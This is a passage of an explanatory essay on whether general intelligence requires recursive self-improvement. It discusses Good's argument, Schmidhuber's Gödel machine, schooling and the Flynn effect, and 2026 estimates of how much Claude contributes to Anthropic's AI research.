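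Researchers could test this the same way in people and machines. They could set 100 unfamiliar problems, give no feedback, and let each test-taker pass 20 answers to an expert, as in the earlier example. They would then compare the share of those 20 answers that were wrong with the share expected from a random choice. Most adults would probably beat chance, because people tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if they are too confident overall.

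The researchers would still have to decide how far above chance is enough and which problems to set. A person might reliably recognise their mistakes in arithmetic but rarely notice when they have misjudged a liar, and a model might show the opposite pattern. So the test would need problems from many fields, just as tests of the abilities themselves do.

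## Whether general intelligence requires self-improvement

An agent that notices its failures on unfamiliar tasks can correct them one by one. Some AI researchers expect a generally intelligent machine to also become better at learning and eventually redesign itself. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves its own ability to improve itself. If general intelligence required that, humans would not have it, because nobody has redesigned their own brain.

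### From Good's argument to the Gödel machine

The idea of self-improving machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better ones.

In Good's argument, self-improvement follows from being better than all humans, including the best engineers. A machine only as capable as a typical adult might not improve itself, since a typical adult can't design an AI system. The argument also doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. Later improvements could be so much harder to find that progress slows.

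Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked out how a machine could rewrite its own program only when it had proved that the change would help. It goes as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for dealing with its surroundings, which can be quite poor, and another program that searches for proofs.
2. It also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the surroundings, and its goal, which is typically to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.
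3. The search program looks for a proof that switching to some particular new code now would bring more expected reward than leaving the current code alone.
4. If it finds one, the machine switches. The new code can replace any part of the old code, including the search program.

The machine compares making a rewrite now with leaving its code alone and continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. Suppose one rewrite would bring a total reward of 110, while the unchanged program would find a better rewrite and earn 130. The machine can't prove that the first rewrite is worth making, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is the best available, given its axioms and its way of searching.

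The proof doesn't have to cover every detail. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to prove which route to the supermarket is best, but it can easily prove that it should leave now and work out the route later.

The machine's main weakness is that Gödel's incompleteness theorems apply to it, so it has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove from its axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related obstacle in 2013. Before a machine hands control to a successor that also acts on proofs, it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that its own methods of proof are always reliable. The machine can therefore prove that a successor's methods are reliable if they are weaker than its own,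 but not if they are equally strong.

A Gödel machine could also become less general by improving itself. Schmidhuber writes that in a world that rewards the same simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the search program. It would then collect reward faster but could no longer adapt if the world changed.

### Learning, learning to learn, and redesign

Schmidhuber uses "policy" for the parts of an agent that can change and "learning algorithm" for whatever changes them. In most systems the learning algorithm is fixed, but in a Gödel machine it is part of the policy, so the machine can change it too. This suggests separating three kinds of improvement that people often call by the same name.

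| Kind of improvement | What a nurse would do | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a skill | Learn to set up a new type of drip | Goertzel, Chollet, Morris and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues, Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Learning to learn | Discover a better way to study, and master the next procedure sooner | Majumdar, in part |
| Redesign | Change how her brain stores memories | None of these writers |

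Majumdar's definition requires an agent to benefit from earlier tasks when it learns new ones, which is a modest form of learning to learn. Thane Ruthenis comes closer to requiring redesign, because he expects a machine to need some ability to reprogram itself while running. But this need not mean changing its hardware or basic design, since people can't do that and he still counts them as generally intelligent.

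Other writers treat redesign as a consequence of AGI. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention self-improvement, but AI research is economically valuable work, so a system that met the definition could probably do much of it. Yampolskiy's AGI, which he equates with superintelligence, could redesign AI systems too.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose authors include Legg and Hutter, explicitly separates general intelligence from self-improvement. It defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually everything. It treats recursive self-improvement as one of four ways to get from AGI to ASI, along with greater scale, new algorithms, and many AGIs working together. A system could therefore be an AGI by this definition without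 ever improving itself.

### Schooling and the Flynn effect

Some of what people learn improves their scores on intelligence tests. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises a person's IQ by about one to five points. They included only studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of high scorers to stay in school longer.

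| How the studies isolated the effect | Points per year of schooling |
|---|---|
| Comparing people who had similar scores before their schooling differed | 1.2 |
| Using laws that made children stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Comparing children just old enough to start school with those just too young | 5.2 |

It is unclear whether these gains add up over twelve years of school. They also may not be gains in g. In 2015 Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary analysed test scores from 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and further tests at about 70. The scores best fitted a model in which education improved particular skills directly, without raising g.

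Whole populations have also improved. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. Flynn attributed much of it to a change in how people think. Someone in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, which comes easily to anyone who has learned to sort things into scientific categories.

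Researchers disagree about whether g rose. The correlations between tests can't show whether it did, since g only describes differences between people. But if g alone had risen, scores should have gone up most on the tests that depend on it most. With the loadings invented earlier, a rise in g of one standard deviation would raise average scores by 0.8 standard deviations on pattern puzzles and 0.5 on digit recall.

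The actual gains don't fit this pattern well. Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier reported in 2013 that tests with higher g loadings tended to show smaller gains, with a correlation of −0.38. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues had found in 2004 that a rise in the underlying abilities could not fully explain the gains in any of the five data sets they examined. But Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek estimated in 2015 that scores on tests of reasoning about new problems had risen by about four points per decade, compared with two for tests of acquired knowledge. The reasoning tests are among the best measures of g. The evidence rules out a rise in g as the only explanation, but g could still have risen somewhat while particular skills improved more.

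Either way, the rise in test scores didn't require anyone to redesign the brain. Its likely causes include longer schooling, better nutrition and health, and smaller families. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that Norwegian conscripts' scores rose and later fell even among brothers, so changes in which families had more children can't be the main reason.

These gains also complicate any definition that uses humans as the standard. Genewein and colleagues point out that education and technology make human performance "a moving target". If scores rose by three points per decade for a century, a machine that matched the median test-taker at the start would outscore only about 2% of people at the end. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by using the people of today as the standard. They also don't count solving a problem by first building an ASI and then asking it for the answer,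 since that would make humans superintelligent already.

### How far one person can go

People can improve how they learn without anyone's help. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it recalled 81% of the ideas, compared with 75% for those who had tested themselves. After a week, the rereaders recalled 42% and the self-testers 56%. Someone who reads about this experiment can use self-testing to study any subject more effectively from then on.

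Monkeys have this ability too. In 1949 Harry Harlow gave monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects. Within a problem, the food was always under the same object. The monkeys learned the early problems slowly by trial and error. Later, they usually needed to look under only one object to know where the food would be.

But people have had little success in improving the capacities that learning depends on. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues reviewed 87 publications on working memory training. People became better at tasks like the ones they had practised, but there was no convincing evidence that their reasoning, reading or arithmetic improved. People can find better ways to use their memory and attention much more easily than they can enlarge them, so they can only partly improve their own ability to learn.

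Ruthenis explains the remaining limits by comparing the mind to a computer on which a user may change some files but not others. In his view, the brain's computing power limits people's general intelligence, which also lacks full "write access" to their instincts. For example, someone afraid of flying may know that the flight is safe but can't delete the fear. They can weaken it slowly and indirectly by taking many flights. Similarly, a student can't decide to find algebra as absorbing as gossip.

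People also lack the knowledge to use such access well. They can already edit DNA, but genes affect intelligence in complicated ways. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied 1.1 million people and found 1,271 genetic variants associated with how long people stayed in education. A typical variant was associated with less than two extra weeks of schooling. Nobody knows how to combine such variants safely to make someone learn better, and an adult's brain would already have developed under the unedited genes.

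Genewein and colleagues think that human intelligence has improved through genetic evolution, the accumulation of culture, and division of labour. Genetic evolution has been too slow to matter much in recent history, whereas an AI system's code and hardware designs can be changed quickly and in detail. A person can therefore learn skills, and partly learn how to learn, but can't redesign the system that does the learning.

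### The same standards for AI

Current language models are worse than people at keeping new skills because their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training, normally stay fixed during use. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the clear practical limitations of today's models.

AI systems have improved themselves most in narrow fields. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used what it had learned to search for better moves, then trained on the results, which improved the next search. Its basic design never changed, and it could play only board games, so repeated self-improvement doesn't make a system general.

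In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code. It replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with experiments, trying each new version on programming problems and keeping promising ones to build on. Its success rate on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. But the program changed only the tools and instructions around a language model, not the model itself.

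Redesigning the model takes a whole laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of this work its own model does. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI:

| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
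| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a brief instruction, while a person supervises |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human involved |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy the solution itself.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and AI models did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model, which might share the first model's mistakes, chose the level.

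The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If the percentages correspond to working time, and the 26% now takes no time while everything else takes as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports this kind of delay at the company, where human code review had become the new bottleneck.

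In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), the AI evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty.

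The two findings are compatible, because METR's interval includes values above and below two and its data are more recent. METR's estimate is independent but hard to check. It relies on Anthropic's own index of test scores, and Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

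In informal polls, some of the company's employees gave much higher estimates, thinking that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment METR published in 2025, sixteen experienced programmers believed that the AI tools of the time had made them 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer.

Recursive improvement requires each advance to help produce the next. Suppose an advance makes AI research 10% more productive, and each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large. The gains of 10%, 6%, 3.6% and so on would level off at a total of 25%. If each gain were instead 1.1 times as large as the one before, the process would continue until something else limited it, such as a shortage of chips. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong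 enough to sustain themselves.

People still direct the work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. So current AI learns skills but retains them poorly, and it contributes to redesign only as part of an organisation that people run.

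### Ability or access

In the online discussion of Ruthenis's essay, another participant pointed out that current models can't retrain themselves or get more computing power unless people arrange it, and that most humans in the models' position couldn't either. This suggests that if general intelligence required the ability to redesign oneself, whether an agent qualified would depend largely on what it was allowed to change.

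If one of two identical copies of an AI model had permission to retrain itself, both would still get the same score on the first day on any test of what they know, how they reason or how fast they learn. If general intelligence required the ability to redesign oneself, only the copy with permission would have it, although both are the same program. After a year that copy might be far ahead, and it could then count as more intelligent because of the abilities it had gained.

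But access alone is not enough. A chess program with permission to edit its own code could not work out what to change. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement could also stall because nobody has a fast, reliable way to tell whether a change has made a system more intelligent in general. Schmidhuber's machine avoids this problem by proving that a change is an improvement, but few real improvements can be proved.

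Researchers could separate ability from access by giving every test-taker the same thing to redesign. Each person or machine would receive a small learning program, a fixed amount of computing power and a month to improve the program. The score would be how much faster it then learned a wide range of new tasks. Skilled humans would do well. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train an AI system to a given level by about two-thirds a year over the past decade, and people discovered most of those algorithms. Those people can't improve their own brains in a comparable way, because they can neither read them in detail nor rewrite them.

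On a test like this, designing systems that learn would be one task among many. Most adults would fail that task, as they would fail at surgery, but this wouldn't make their intelligence less general.
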